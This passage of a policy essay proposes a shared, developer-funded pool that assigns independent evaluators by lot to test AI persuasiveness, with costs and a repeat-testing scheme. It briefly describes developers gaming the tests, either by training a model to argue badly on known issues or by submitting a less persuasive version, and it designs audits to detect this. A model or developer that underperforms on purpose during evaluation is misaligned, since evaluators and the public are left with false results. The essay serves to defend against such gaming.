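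Every type of evaluator has conflicts of interest, but the conflicts differ. A developer may want a low persuasiveness score before a release, an academic may want a striking one, and a government may want whichever result suits its industry. If several evaluators use the same method, their results are less likely to all be biased in the same direction.

### A design for persuasion tests

The arrangement in Gujarat could be adapted to AI persuasion. Developers would pay into a pool in proportion to their revenue. A body that no developer controls would collect the money, keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to models by lot, so developers couldn't choose who tested their models. The list could include universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

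Every evaluator would follow the same preregistered protocol. Participants would talk to an AI model, a professional canvasser or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The protocol would fix the instructions, the analysis and the main outcome, which could be the change in participants' opinions a month later. Evaluators would also measure participants' opinions immediately after the conversation and a small donation. Shortly before each test, the central body would draw ten policy issues at random from a longer secret list, so that developers couldn't train a model to argue badly about them.

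The evaluator would test the version the developer planned to release, and the developer would have to report any later change. After release, a second evaluator would repeat the test on one model in five, using ordinary accounts. The developer couldn't easily tell which conversations belonged to the test, so this would also reveal whether it had supplied a less persuasive version for the first test.

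The central body would publish every result on a date fixed in advance, with the margin of error and the anonymised ratings. The developer could add a reply but not delay publication. The evaluators would withhold the transcripts and any instructions that could help someone build a more manipulative model.

Suppose that the pool tested five models in each round. With 2,450 people per group, enough to detect a 2-point gap when ratings have a standard deviation of 25, a round would need:

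(5 models + 1 canvasser group + 1 control group) × 2,450 = 17,150 conversations

A 20-minute session again costs £4, and most of the other figures in the table are rough assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main sessions | 17,150 × £4 | £68,600 |
| Five-minute follow-up after a month | 17,150 × £1 | £17,150 |
| Recruitment website's fee | One third of the payments above | £28,600 |
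| Canvassers, who wait as long as they talk | 2,450 × 28 minutes at £140 an hour | £160,100 |
| Repeat test of one model, with its own control group | 4,900 × £4, plus the fee | £26,100 |
| Staff | Six people for three months, at £100,000 a year each | £150,000 |
| **Total** | | **About £450,000** |

That is about £90,000 per model. The table leaves out the donations themselves and the cost of running the models, which would be small for text conversations. Its figures are also based on everyone returning for the follow-up. To allow for a third of participants dropping out, the pool would have to recruit 50% more people, which would raise the total to around £600,000 if the number of canvasser conversations rose too.

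At the lower figure, four rounds a year would cost £1.8 million. OpenAI alone could pay that with less than 0.01% of the $35 billion in revenue it projected for 2026. Recruiting enough canvassers would be harder than finding the money. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations about policy, or roughly 51 each. At that rate, a round would need 48 canvassers. The pool could instead test the canvassers once a year and compare models with the neutral chat in the other rounds, which would save at least £480,000 a year. Participants would be easier to find, because one person can discuss several issues. In the 2026 study, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

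The repeat tests would deter large distortions better than small ones. Each test would measure a model's effect with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between two honest tests would have a margin of about 2 points. An evaluator who lowered a score by 4 points would almost certainly stand out if someone repeated the test, but one who lowered it by a single point would usually escape. An evaluator who tested one model per round would have this chance of facing at least one repeat in a year:

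1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Developers could object that waiting for a test would delay their releases. An evaluator with participants ready could finish the main sessions in a week or two, so the immediate ratings would be available before the release. The monthly follow-up could come after the release, as long as the developer had said in advance what it would do if most of the effect lasted. A developer could also object that a random evaluator might not know how to get the best performance from its model. The developer could then suggest better instructions, and the evaluator would test them on an extra group and report those results separately.

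If a shared protocol used a poor measure, every evaluator would repeat the mistake, so researchers should remain free to run different experiments on the same models. The protocol also wouldn't cover dependence on a chatbot. To study that well, evaluators would need usage records, which would require the developer's cooperation and users' consent.

The pool also needs someone to make developers take part. Companies could add participation to their White House pledges, but those with the most to hide could refuse. The European Commission could appoint the pool's evaluators as its independent experts, because it can already demand access to a model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support outside evaluators, including how to pay for them. The proposal could include having someone other than the company choose Anthropic's evaluators.
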